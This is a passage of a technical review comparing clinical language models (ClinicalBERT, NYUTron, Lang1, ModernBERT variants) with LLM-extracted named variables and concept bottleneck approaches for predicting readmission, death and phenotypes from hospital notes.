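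Huang and colleagues built ClinicalBERT by taking ordinary BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, and continuing the pretraining on MIMIC-III notes. (Another team released a similarly named model, Clinical BERT, at about the same time.) The extra pretraining raised accuracy on the gap-filling task from 50% to 86% on clinical notes. ClinicalBERT's vectors also agreed better than Word2Vec's with physicians' judgements of which medical terms are similar, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.55 on about 30 pairs of terms.

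The effect on prognosis was much smaller. After fine-tuning, ClinicalBERT predicted 30-day readmission from discharge summaries with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.692 for ordinary BERT. The scores varied by about 0.02 between test sets, so the gain is about as large as the noise. Because discharge summaries usually come too late to change anything, Huang and colleagues repeated the test with notes from the first days of the stay. With the shorter of two time limits, ClinicalBERT had an AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.648 for a regression on word counts.

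The team worried about alarm fatigue, so it measured what share of readmissions the model finds when 80% of its flags must be correct. The model found 24%, which is too optimistic for a hospital. The study's scores are consistent with one another only if about half the patients in the test sets were readmitted, while 6.5% of admissions in the full cohort led to a readmission. At that rate, only about 22% of the flags would be correct at the same cut-off.

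### NYUTron and the work it saves

Huang and colleagues advised hospitals to pretrain on their own notes, since MIMIC-III covers intensive care at one hospital. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, did so on a far larger scale. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) pretrained NYUTron, a BERT-type model with 109 million parameters, on 7.25 million notes (4.1 billion words) about 387,144 patients. Pretraining took three weeks on 24 graphics processors. The team then fine-tuned the whole model for five tasks and compared it on four of them with boosted trees that used structured data.

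| Task | NYUTron's AUROC | Inputs of the structured baseline | NYUTron's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.799 | length of stay, emergency admission, comorbidity score, recent emergency visits | 0.054 |
| Death in hospital | 0.949 | age, 11 vital signs and laboratory values, department | 0.074 |
| Length of stay, in four ranges | 0.787 | 12 items such as age, postcode and procedure | 0.123 |
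| Denial of the insurance claim | 0.872 | 12 items such as insurer, age and the patient's name | 0.147 |
| Comorbidity score, in ranges | 0.894 | none | – |

The main argument for this approach is that it saves labour. Most published prediction models never reach patients, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues largely blame structured inputs, because someone has to find each field in the record, clean it and keep supplying it to the model. Clinicians already record what they consider important in their notes. A model that reads only the note needs none of this preparation, and developers can add a task using just notes labelled with the new outcomes.

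Pretraining needs no labels. In Healthcare Innovation's *Q&A*, Eric Oermann, the paper's senior author, said that this lets a hospital draw on many kinds of data "without the pain and the cost of labeling data". Fine-tuning does need labels, but for readmission or death, software can look them up in the patient's record. For phenotyping, somebody has to review charts to establish who really has heart failure, for example, whichever kind of model the hospital is building.

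The team's mortality baseline shows how hard it is to assemble structured inputs. They couldn't obtain urine output, the Glasgow Coma Scale (a score of consciousness) or whether the patient was on a ventilator, so they left these out. NYUTron's gain on mortality is therefore measured against an established score with important parts missing.

The only baseline that used the notes was a set of boosted trees on word counts, which the team tried for readmission. Its AUROC was 0.128 lower than NYUTron's and well below that of the four structured items. In the ClinicalBERT tests, word counts trailed by only about 0.03 on early notes. The data differ, but the word-count baseline at NYU may have been weak.

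No baseline gave the boosted trees variables extracted from the notes, such as diagnoses, symptoms and living circumstances, so the results show only that notes plus a fine-tuned model beat a handful of structured items. Better structured inputs might have come closer. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.743 without notes, on a par with note-based models, using inputs such as disease categories, laboratory results grouped by organ system, and drug ingredients.

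With 100 or 1,000 labelled discharge notes, NYUTron did about as well as the readmission baseline, which uses four numbers from the structured record, and it did better only with more notes. It reached an AUROC of about 0.75 with 10,000 examples, while the same network without pretraining needed 100,000. With all 392,336 examples, GatorTron, which the University of Florida had pretrained on its own patients' notes, matched NYUTron. A hospital can therefore use a model pretrained elsewhere, and Oermann recommended in Healthcare IT News' *NYU Langone Health LLM can predict hospital readmissions* that others do this and fine-tune it with "a small sample of local data". By the team's figures, a sample of 1,000 would be too small to beat the baseline.

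NYUTron did not process whole notes either, because its team cut every note off after 512 tokens for the prediction tasks. The discharge notes in the 2022 run described below averaged about 1,180 words, so the model used at most about 43% of an average note. The cutoff would have removed a remark such as "not managing at home" from the end of a long note. Supporters can fairly reply that the results are impressive for less than half a note and that the rest might improve them.

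The team also compared NYUTron with six physicians on 20 discharge summaries, 11 of them from patients who returned within 30 days. At the same false alarm rate, NYUTron identified nine of the 11 and the median physician identified half. Oermann told Healthcare Innovation that one very senior physician had outperformed the model. Twenty cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and five of the six physicians were neurosurgeons or neurosurgery residents judging patients from across the hospital system.

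### The 2022 run on live discharges

From January to April 2022, NYUTron ran inside the hospital's live record system. Whenever a doctor signed a discharge note, the software computed a readmission risk, which the system could email to that doctor. Of the 29,286 discharges covered, 3,271 (11.2%) were followed by a readmission within 30 days. The AUROC was 0.787, close to the 0.799 from tests on past notes. NYUTron flagged 2,692 of the readmissions, a sensitivity of 82.3%, and its positive predictive value was 20.6%.

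These percentages imply that the software flagged about 13,100 patients, or 45% of everyone discharged. About one in five flagged patients returned, compared with 3.6% of the others. That difference is useful, but no hospital can give special attention to nearly half the patients it discharges. The team had set the cut-off at a predicted risk of only 7% to catch more than 80% of readmissions. A hospital could choose a higher cut-off, which would flag fewer patients but miss more readmissions.

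Some of the flags were also of little use. Physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron correctly flagged and judged 39 of them to be planned. NYUTron gave the planned readmissions an average risk of 82%, compared with 32% for the unplanned ones, probably because discharge notes often mention a planned return. In those cases the model is partly repeating the doctor's schedule. The reviewers considered 27 of the 100 readmissions preventable. If that share held for all the correct flags, about one flag in 18 would point to a preventable readmission. The estimate is rough because the sample wasn't representative. It included 20 cases from each of five large departments, half with the highest predicted risks and half with the lowest.

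The team tied no action to the predictions, so the run could measure their accuracy but not any benefit to patients. Jiang, Liu and colleagues wrote that the ultimate validation must come from randomised trials of interventions based on the predictions. They suggested follow-up calls for low-risk patients and taking care not to discharge high-risk patients too early. Their group's next large study, in 2025, again tested predictions on past notes, and no study has yet shown that this family of models benefits patients.

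### Successors since 2025

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lang1, a family of models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, pretrained on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone's records and 627 billion tokens of web text. Unlike BERT, these models learn to predict the next token, as chatbots do. For each task, the team gave the model a note followed by a multiple-choice question, such as whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days, and took the probability the model gave to each answer.

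Before fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter version performed close to chance on the same five tasks, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.56 on notes from 2024. Its answers to reading-comprehension questions had improved steadily during pretraining, but its clinical predictions had not. Fine-tuning on each task raised the AUROCs to between 0.77 and 0.96. A model evidently doesn't learn which notes precede a readmission just by learning to predict text. Frozen embeddings might still work, because the team tested the models before fine-tuning by asking them for answers directly, and a classifier trained on their vectors might have found the signal. Pretraining did help when fine-tuning followed, since the same network without pretraining had an AUROC 0.07 lower on readmission. A single version fine-tuned on all five tasks together came within 0.01 of the separate versions on each task, which strengthens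 the claim that one model can serve many purposes.

The fine-tuned Lang1 also beat much larger general models that had no fine-tuning, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The margin was 0.24 for insurance denials but only 0.017 for deaths in hospital, where the best general model already scored 0.942. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because the team couldn't get its probabilities. Instead they asked it each question ten times and counted the answers, which allows only eleven possible scores per patient and produces many ties. Much stronger general models have appeared since. The team again tested only language models, not an extraction pipeline, and again cut the notes off at 512 tokens to keep the comparison with NYUTron fair. Pretraining the one-billion-parameter version took 30 days on 64 graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $180,000.

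*Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) and *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) raise the length limit by building on ModernBERT, a newer general model that accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for most notes in one piece. To reduce computation, two-thirds of its attention layers compare each token only with its neighbours, so a remark can directly influence distant parts of the note only in the remaining third.

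Sounack and colleagues fine-tuned several models for a phenotyping task, recognising 14 conditions in 2,270 MIMIC-III notes. The models' F1 scores, averaged with more weight for more common conditions, are below.

| Model | Maximum tokens | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT | 512 | 0.258 |
| Clinical-BigBird | 4,096 | 0.265 |
| Clinical-Longformer | 4,096 | 0.464 |
| ModernBERT, general text only | 8,192 | 0.484 |
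| Clinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 0.549 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 0.581 |

Accepting longer text evidently helps, but it isn't enough, since Clinical-BigBird accepts eight times as many tokens as Clinical BERT and scored almost the same. Even the best score in the table is low for a task whose answers are in the notes. A larger BioClinical ModernBERT reached only 0.608.

These results also bear on whether a hospital needs a clinical model. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that fine-tuned clinical models with 345 million parameters substantially outperformed much larger general models that were given only instructions and examples. *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search* (2024) found that general models did better at a different task, matching short queries to clinical text with a similar meaning. In the tests by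 Sounack and colleagues, extra pretraining on biomedical and clinical text raised the smaller ModernBERT's F1 by 0.097 and the larger one's by only 0.025. The team collected 20 clinical datasets to get more variety, but MIMIC, which comes from a single hospital, supplied over 95% of the words.

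## The case for having a language model fill in named variables

A large language model can turn even a remark like "not managing at home" into a variable that a person can read. Developers ask it a written question, such as "Does the patient manage at home?", and store the answer in a named column, called an LLM-extracted variable. This needs no dictionary, and a clinician can compare the variable with the note, but it is only as reliable as the model's answers.

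### A written question for each variable

The team starts with a schema, which lists the variables, an instruction for each and the answers the model may give. For the invented note it might look like this, with the answers a careful person would give:

| Variable | Instruction | Allowed answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Did the patient have one on this admission? Go by the latest finding. | present, suspected, ruled out, not documented | ruled out |
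| Breast cancer | Has the patient had it? Ignore relatives. | yes, no, not documented | not documented |
| Ejection fraction | Give the latest value. | a percentage, or not documented | 20% |
| Alcohol | Does the patient drink? | currently, in the past, never, not documented | in the past |
| Smoking | Does the patient smoke? | currently, in the past, never, not documented | not documented |
| Copes at home | Does the patient manage daily life at home? | yes, no, not documented | no |

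The model receives the note and the schema and fills in the last column. The instruction "Go by the latest finding" replaces the pipeline's list of triggers, its rule that "neg" applies to the words before it, and its rule that "ruled out" overrides "possible". A dictionary would miss the last row, but one question covers all the ways clinicians describe such trouble, provided the model understands them.

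The "not documented" option matters because the note doesn't mention smoking. Without it, the language model would have to guess, and a "no" would make the man look the same as a patient who told the doctor he had never smoked. The team can turn each answer into its own column of zeros and ones, so that a statistical model gives "copes at home: no" and "copes at home: not documented" separate weights.

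Having a language model fill in named variables leaves much less to build than a pipeline of trained models does. The baseline in *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes*, a 2026 study of language models, needed six fine-tuned models. One tagged 27 types of entity, three judged whom a finding concerned, when it applied and how certain it was, and two linked findings to details such as dates. Handwritten rules then corrected the output. A single language model can do all of this in one pass, though the wording of the instructions may change its answers.

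### Predictions that depend only on named concepts

A table of LLM-extracted variables can feed a concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define as a model of the form

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, such as a note, g turns it into a list of concepts that people have named, and f predicts the outcome y from that list. f must receive only these concepts, so a person can change one of them and see exactly how the prediction changes.

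Suppose a logistic regression for readmission, with made-up weights, starts from −2.4 and adds 0.5 for heart failure, 0.4 for an ejection fraction below 30%, 0.7 for a pulmonary embolism, 0.2 for living alone and 0.8 for not coping at home. The invented patient has all of these except the embolism, so the correct total is −0.5, a risk of 38%. If the language model wrongly records the embolism as present, the total rises to 0.2 and the risk to 55%. A clinician who sees that entry and "CT neg" in the note can correct it, which brings the risk back to 38%. If the language model had recorded the embolism correctly but answered "not documented" for coping at home, and that answer had no weight of its own, the risk would have been 21%.

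Koh and colleagues stress that editing a concept shows how the model responds, and that the model may use a concept that predicts the outcome without causing it. We therefore can't conclude that a carer would lower this man's risk from 38% to 21%.

Their experiments used images. For knee X-rays, the model first predicted ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and then graded the arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Its typical error was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on how the team trained it, compared with 0.44 for a model without the bottleneck, so predicting the features first did not reduce accuracy. When the team replaced two of the ten predicted features with the radiologists' own values, the error fell to about 0.3. On photographs of 200 bird species, the three versions with the bottleneck misidentified 20% to 24% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the model without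 it.

Arthritis grading suits the method unusually well because radiologists define the grade by those features. Phenotyping is often similar, since doctors diagnose many diseases from a known list of findings. There is no such list for readmission. If the concepts leave out something that matters, f cannot recover it.

Giving f the note's embedding as well as the variables is an obvious remedy, but when a clinician corrects a variable, the prediction may not change as it should because the embedding may still contain the uncorrected information. Koh and colleagues point out this drawback for any connection that bypasses the concepts.

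### Extra information in the scores

Corrections can fail even without a bypass. In one version of the knee model, Koh and colleagues trained both steps together and gave the concepts very little weight compared with the final grade. Replacing the predicted concept values with the radiologists' values then made the grade predictions slightly worse, because the predicted values had diverged from the concepts and f had learned to use them.

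*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens when concepts are scored between 0 and 1 rather than yes or no. If a bird doesn't have a gray breast, a person enters 0 for that concept, but a model may give 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is gray, and that 0.2 is a hint about the species.

The same could happen with the invented note. Suppose the language model scores "Does the patient have a pulmonary embolism?" at 0.15 for this patient and 0.01 for one whose note never mentions embolism. Neither patient has an embolism, but the 0.15 reflects that a doctor was worried enough to start heparin. If such patients die more often, f will use the 0.15, although the column is named "pulmonary embolism". If a clinician corrects the entry to 0, the prediction may get worse.

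According to Feng and colleagues, the risk is greatest when developers train the extraction and the prediction together, because training rewards any score that helps predict the outcome. A general language model that has never seen the outcomes is safer. Yes-or-no answers leave less room for hints about the outcome, but they discard the model's uncertainty. The first system to apply the idea to clinical notes with a large language model shows how much this can reduce accuracy.

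### CHiLL

McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, had experts write yes-or-no questions, put them to a language model called Flan-T5 and fitted a logistic regression to the answers. Nobody trained Flan-T5 on clinical examples. The team split each note into at most four chunks of up to 512 tokens and computed a score for each question from the probabilities of the next word:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

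If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10, the score is 0.75. The highest score from any chunk became the patient's value.

For three tasks on MIMIC-III, the team asked about the ten most common billing codes in the training data, which let them compare the answers with the codes. They also asked whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. The AUROCs below have margins of error of 0.02 to 0.04.

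| Input | Phenotyping | Readmission in 30 days | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, fine-tuned Clinical BERT | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.874 |
| Weighted counts of 30,000 words | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 |
| The ten actual billing codes | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 |
| Ten questions, yes or no | 0.651 | 0.589 | 0.699 |
| Ten questions, scores | 0.705 | 0.614 | 0.752 |
| Twelve questions, scores | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 |

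The twelve questions did clearly worse than word counts on all three tasks. That is a poor result for accuracy, but twelve numbers per patient is very little, and when the team limited the word counts to 100 words, the questions did better. (Phenotyping favours the actual codes because the team's phenotypes came from billing codes in the first place.)

The yes-or-no answers predicted death about as well as the actual codes, with AUROCs of 0.699 and 0.697, and switching to scores raised the AUROC to 0.752. McInerney and colleagues attribute such gains to the uncertainty that the scores preserve. That may be right, since billing codes are unreliable. But a heart failure score that predicts death better than the heart failure code does might also reflect how sick the patient sounds, the kind of extra information Feng and colleagues describe. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

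The added questions raise a similar problem. With them, the AUROC for death rose from 0.752 to 0.806, but "Is the condition life-threatening?" comes close to asking for the prediction itself. The paper warns that a question such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" moves the problem, because somebody then has to explain the answer. It recommends asking about things a person can verify in the record, such as an enlarged heart.

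In a fourth task, a radiologist wrote 105 questions for sorting chest X-ray reports into 12 categories. Classification using the answers reached an AUROC of 0.889, against 0.991 for a fine-tuned Clinical BERT. The comparison favours BERT because the correct labels came from a program that searches the reports for certain wordings.

The readable weights helped expose a possible reporting habit. An "apical lucency", a dark area at the top of the lung, suggests air around the lung, which can cause part of the lung to collapse. But the regression counted it as evidence against collapse. The team suspects that radiologists who find something as urgent as air around the lung often don't go on to report the collapse. Anyone who sees that weight can question it, whereas the same habit could go unnoticed in an embedding.

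### ClinStructor

CHiLL needs a person to think of the questions, but *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) has the language model do that as well. For each of 1,000 intensive-care admission notes, half of them from patients who died, the model proposed 20 questions that might help predict death and rated their importance. The team grouped the 20,000 proposals that had the same wording or the same short name, added up the ratings in each group and kept the top 50. These include "what is the patient's age?" and "what is the patient's history of social habits?"

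The language model then answered all 50 questions for every patient in free text, writing "N/A" when the note had nothing relevant. About 40% of the answers were "N/A" with Llama 3.3 70B as the model, and about 50% with Qwen 2.5 32B. The team then fine-tuned a smaller language model to predict death from the questions and answers, and fine-tuned the same model on the raw notes for comparison. The notes were MIMIC-III discharge summaries, cut down to the sections with information known at admission.

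With Llama's answers, the best AUROC was 0.860, compared with 0.889 from the raw notes. With Qwen's, it was 0.869, compared with 0.882. The raw notes scored higher for all eight smaller models the team tried, so the loss is real, though small. It was largest, at about 0.04, for the two smallest models. A few questions were enough to come close to the best scores. In the Llama version, the top ten questions gave an AUROC of 0.849. In the Qwen version, the top ten gave only 0.741, but the top 20 gave 0.849.

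In exchange, the hospital gains control over what goes into the prediction. As with INSIGHT's list of findings, it can delete anything that reveals the outcome, and any question about a characteristic the model shouldn't use, such as gender. It can't do this reliably with a raw note, where even the pronouns reveal the patient's gender.

The gain in interpretability is smaller. The final predictor is a fine-tuned language model, so a clinician can see which answers went in but not how each one affected the risk, as K and colleagues acknowledge. The answers are also free text, so the answer about age could be "82, found unresponsive". Some questions are so broad ("what are the patient's significant past medical conditions?") that the result is more like a summary under 50 headings than a table of facts. K and colleagues also argue that a fixed format should help a model transfer between hospitals,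 which is plausible, but their experiments used only MIMIC-III.

Feng and colleagues also had a language model propose the questions, but they kept the final predictor simple. They used part of the data to find the phrases that best predict the outcome, then gave the model a summary of those phrases and asked it for yes-or-no questions based on them. They used the remaining data to decide which questions to keep. The method can therefore find a variable that no clinician listed, if the relevant wording is among the phrases.

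At one hospital, an existing model for readmission after heart failure used laboratory values and nursing charts and had an AUROC of 0.60. Adding four questions about the notes raised it to 0.64 on 500 patients, with a margin of error of 0.06, so the improvement may be due to chance. Four clinicians found the new questions more relevant than the variables from the other methods. One question was whether the patient's follow-up appointments were scheduled, which a hospital can act on.

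### How often the answers are right

All these systems depend on the language model's answers, and tests on ordinary hospital notes are scarce. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran several openly available models on the notes of 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital between 2017 and 2022. They used the models to find each patient's other diseases and compared the results with an existing chart review.

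The table below shows the effect of their errors in the hypothetical group used earlier for extraction pipelines, in which 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a condition that triples the risk of death. The last column is the risk ratio a researcher would observe with each model's average accuracy.

| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Observed risk ratio (true value 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
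| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| phi 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 2.4 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, finds nearly every case, but in this group it would flag 2,425 patients to find 970. A model that answers "yes" whenever a note mentions a disease, even if the patient denies having it or a relative has it, would produce this pattern. Phi 4 misses almost a fifth of the cases but still does as well as Llama-3-70B because it raises fewer false alarms. Some of the false alarms may be real cases that the chart reviewers missed.

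Martin and colleagues also found that accuracy varied considerably between conditions, which the averages hide, and that each model had its own quirks. A hospital therefore has to check each variable separately, and again if it switches models. Martin and colleagues still judge the models good enough to consider as a replacement for some administrative data, such as billing codes. Much stronger models now exist, though a hospital that has to keep its notes on its own computers may not be able to run them.

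### Giving the model less text

Long notes make the task harder and more expensive, so many systems first search for the relevant passages. They usually split the note into chunks, compute an embedding of each, and give the language model the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The embeddings only help to find text, and the output is still a named variable.

*Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* (Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with CLEAR, a search by clinical terms. A language model first lists all the clinical terms in a collection of notes. The software keeps those related to the variable, such as "homeless" for housing, and adds synonyms from the UMLS and GPT-4. It then finds these terms in each note and passes the 150 words on either side to a language model, which labels the variable as present, absent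 or uncertain.

The study tested six language models on 18 variables, 13 from the notes of patients treated for opioid addiction at Stanford and five from chest X-ray reports.

| Text given to the model | Average F1 | Tokens per note | Seconds per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages around clinical terms (CLEAR) | 0.90 | 1,100 | 5 |
| Chunks found by embedding | 0.86 | 3,800 | 17 |
| Full note | 0.79 | 6,100 | 20 |

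On the addiction notes, GPT-4 scored 0.97 with CLEAR and 0.90 with the full note. The extra text seems to lower its score even though the full note is well within its input limit. The embedding search mostly found the same passages as CLEAR, but often ranked the crucial one too low.

Searching by terms partly brings back the pipeline's dictionary problem. When the team skipped the first step and searched only for synonyms from the UMLS and GPT-4, the average F1 on the addiction notes fell from 0.97 to 0.86, and the F1 for substance use disorder fell by 0.40. Even combined, these sources missed some of the wording Stanford's clinicians use. A remark like "not managing at home" would reach the model only if the first step had listed it as a clinical term. Otherwise, the model would probably answer "absent".

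Two features of the test make the scores less informative than they look. The annotators gave the same label to conditions a note denied and conditions it didn't mention, so the study can't show whether models distinguish the two. The team also used diagnosis codes and keywords to choose its 420 test notes from the addiction clinic, to limit the number of notes without the conditions. Positive predictive value, and therefore F1, would be lower on unselected notes, where most conditions are rare.

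Language models still save a lot of time. A physician needed 57 seconds per variable per note, or about 3,300 hours for the 13 variables in the 16,031 training notes. Lopez and colleagues estimate 101 hours for their fastest model and 997 for their slowest.

### Rules first, then a language model

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, converted 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV-Note into tables, using the simplest tool that could handle each section. Handwritten rules split the summaries into sections. (*CNSight*, a comparison of tools for this step, *CNSight* (2025), found that a light rule-based tool still does well on free text, although large language models such as GPT-5 did best overall.)

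Rules alone extracted the patient's sex, the hospital service and the destination after discharge. For five more sections, the software tried rules first and called a language model from Google's Gemini family only when the rules failed. In the section on the patient's condition at discharge, for instance, the software deleted the standard phrases and sent the whole section to the model if any text remained. Rules could handle 99% of the allergy lists but only 20% of the lists of procedures. Another five sections, including medications and past medical history, always went to the model.

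The schema for past medical history would suit the invented note. Each entry has a name, a category (condition, intervention, substance or functional status), a time (current or past) and a subject (the patient or a family member, with the relation). "Mother had breast cancer" becomes a condition whose subject is a family member, with the relation given as mother. "EtOH: quit 2015" becomes a past substance. The software rejects any output that doesn't fit the schema and makes the model try again.

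The whole job cost €1,895, less than a cent per summary. Using the language model for everything would have cost an estimated €2,216, so the rules saved only 14.5%. At these prices, being open to inspection by anyone is a better argument for rules than the savings.

Three doctors compared the extracted items with the source text, for 171 patients per section. The share of correct items ranged from 92.2% for important test results to 99.8% for allergies. In past medical history, 95.2% of items were correct, but only 72.8% of patients had a history without any mistake, because a history has about 12 items on average. The 95.2% figure is relevant to someone who needs one fact from the table, and the 72.8% figure to someone who needs the complete history.

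The mistakes were mostly omissions. Among 13,744 judgements, the doctors recorded 231 missing items, 157 wrong details such as a dose or category, 42 changed meanings and only 14 invented items. The smallest model in Calgary did nearly the reverse. The Gemini models are stronger, but the tasks also differ. A model is more likely to give a false "yes" when asked whether a patient has a specific disease, and more likely to leave things out when asked to list everything. Omissions are harder for a clinician to catch because nothing in the table points to them.

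Schwethelm and colleagues found no reliable way to divide the history of the present illness, the account of the hospital stay and the discharge instructions into fields, so they left these sections as plain text. A remark like "not managing at home" would often be in one of them. The team also tried having a language model design the schemas but found the results unsatisfactory, so clinicians helped write the schemas. ClinStructor's generated questions worked reasonably well, but they only had to support one prediction task.

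### Rules, trained models and language models on the same notes

*Automated extraction of fluoropyrimidine treatment and treatment-related toxicities from clinical notes* (Wu, Kreider and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the same 236 notes about cancer patients in Pittsburgh. Fluoropyrimidines are chemotherapy drugs that can damage the heart and the skin of the hands and feet. The task was to detect mentions of the drugs and of four categories related to side effects.

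| Method | F1, drugs | F1, side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.797 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 0.889 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions plus corrected mistakes | 1.000 | 0.965 |

With instructions alone, the language model did worse than the rules on both tasks. It overtook them on side effects after the team collected its mistakes on the training notes and added worked corrections to the instructions. So the best result, like the rules, needed notes annotated by experts. A logistic regression on weighted word counts scored 0.914 on side effects, higher than either the rules or ClinicalBERT. With so few notes, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

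After one correction, the model counted swelling in both legs as heart failure, which matched the experts' definition of the category. Swollen legs have other causes too, so a column named "heart failure" would contain some patients without it.

The ClinicalBERT in this comparison classifies text, while a trained NER tagger marks names in it. Results on tagging are mixed. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) cites a multilingual comparison in which language models given only instructions did worse than trained taggers, and another study in which language models trained further on tagging tasks matched them.

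Training data can matter more than the type of model. Dong, Delange and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records*, compared rules, a fine-tuned French language model called CamemBERT, and Mixtral, a larger model given only instructions, using 12,119 annotated sentences from a hospital in Rennes. CamemBERT did best overall, with an F1 above 0.94 for five of six conditions. For the sixth, a family history of cancer, it scored 0.73 and the rules scored 0.94, because the training sentences contained very few examples. The mother's breast cancer in the invented note is an example of such a family history.

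Annotation was also faster than for a tagger. The specialists labelled a whole sentence in 1.2 to 2.9 seconds, compared with 7.8 to 16.5 seconds for systems that need every name marked.

Language models have their clearest advantage when clinicians describe the same thing in many different ways. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, a 2026 study of Japanese primary care notes, found that they did far better than search patterns on such items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, averaged an F1 of 0.875 when given a few examples in its instructions. Gemma 2 27B, an open model fine-tuned on 500 notes, averaged 0.906, a difference that could be due to chance. A clinic can run Gemma on its own computers, which keeps the notes on site.

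## Which approach predicts better

Extracted variables can be accurate and still omit information that matters for predicting an outcome. Few studies have made a fair comparison with embeddings by testing both on the same patients and the same outcome, and their results depend on the task, the number of patients and the kind of text model. The oldest substantial comparison is on phenotyping, where the note usually contains the answer.

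### Ten conditions in 1,610 discharge summaries

In *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018) had clinicians label 1,610 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III for which of ten conditions each patient had. The clinicians labelled every summary at least twice, which took over 500 hours.

To extract variables, the team ran cTAKES and counted how often each concept code appeared in a summary, with separate counts for denied findings. Conventional classifiers, such as a random forest, then predicted each condition from the counts. One version used all 11,094 codes that cTAKES found, and another used only the codes that clinicians considered relevant to the condition.

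For the text-based approach, the team used a convolutional neural network, which replaces each word with a learned vector and applies many small filters to every phrase of up to five words. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response in the summary, so a single informative phrase counts fully however long the text is. The team trained one network per condition directly on the labelled summaries, so these are end-to-end models, though small by today's standards.

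| Condition | Network, F1 | All codes, F1 | Chosen codes, F1 | Network, AUROC | Chosen codes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Advanced heart disease | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Advanced lung disease | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Chronic neurological disease | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Chronic pain | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
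| Alcohol abuse | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Substance abuse | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Obesity | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Psychiatric disorders | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Depression | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The network had the highest F1 on eight of the ten conditions, and its average F1 was 0.10 higher than that of the chosen codes. Their average AUROC was the same. F1 depends on the cut-off that turns scores into yes or no, but AUROC doesn't, so part of the network's advantage may come from a better-placed cut-off, which a hospital could adjust for either method. The rest may be real, because false alarms among the highest-ranked patients lower F1 more than AUROC.

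The largest gap was for obesity, but the percentages imply that only about 20 patients in the test set were obese. The network found 19 of them with no false alarms, while the classifier with all the codes found 16 and wrongly flagged nine other patients. A preprint of the study, *A Comparison of Rule-Based and Deep Learning Models for Patient Phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2017), reported that the network scored higher on all ten conditions, by up to 37 points of F1. In the journal version, the classifier with all the codes scored slightly higher on two conditions, and the network's largest lead over it was 26 points.

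Advanced heart disease shows one reason the codes predicted less well. An ejection fraction of 30% or less met the clinicians' definition, but a history of heart failure alone did not, because it is too common. The invented patient would qualify because of "EF 20%". The network learned phrases such as "cardiomyopathy, EF 15", but the cTAKES codes recorded heart failure without the measurement. A search pattern for ejection fractions would have captured the number. This result is therefore stronger evidence against bare lists of codes than against named variables in general.

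Giving the network the codes as well as the text did not improve its performance. Clinicians also rated the five most influential phrases or codes for each condition from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a direct sign of it). The network's phrases averaged 2.44. The codes, which include very general ones such as "Heart" and "Chest", averaged 1.90.

The study also tested the simplest form of note embedding, which averages the vectors of all the words in a summary. A logistic regression trained on these averages had an AUROC close to 0.5, no better than chance, for all ten conditions. Some summaries had more than 4,000 words, and Gehrmann and colleagues concluded that averaging had smoothed out the informative ones. Many transformer embeddings are also averages, but of vectors that reflect each word's context.

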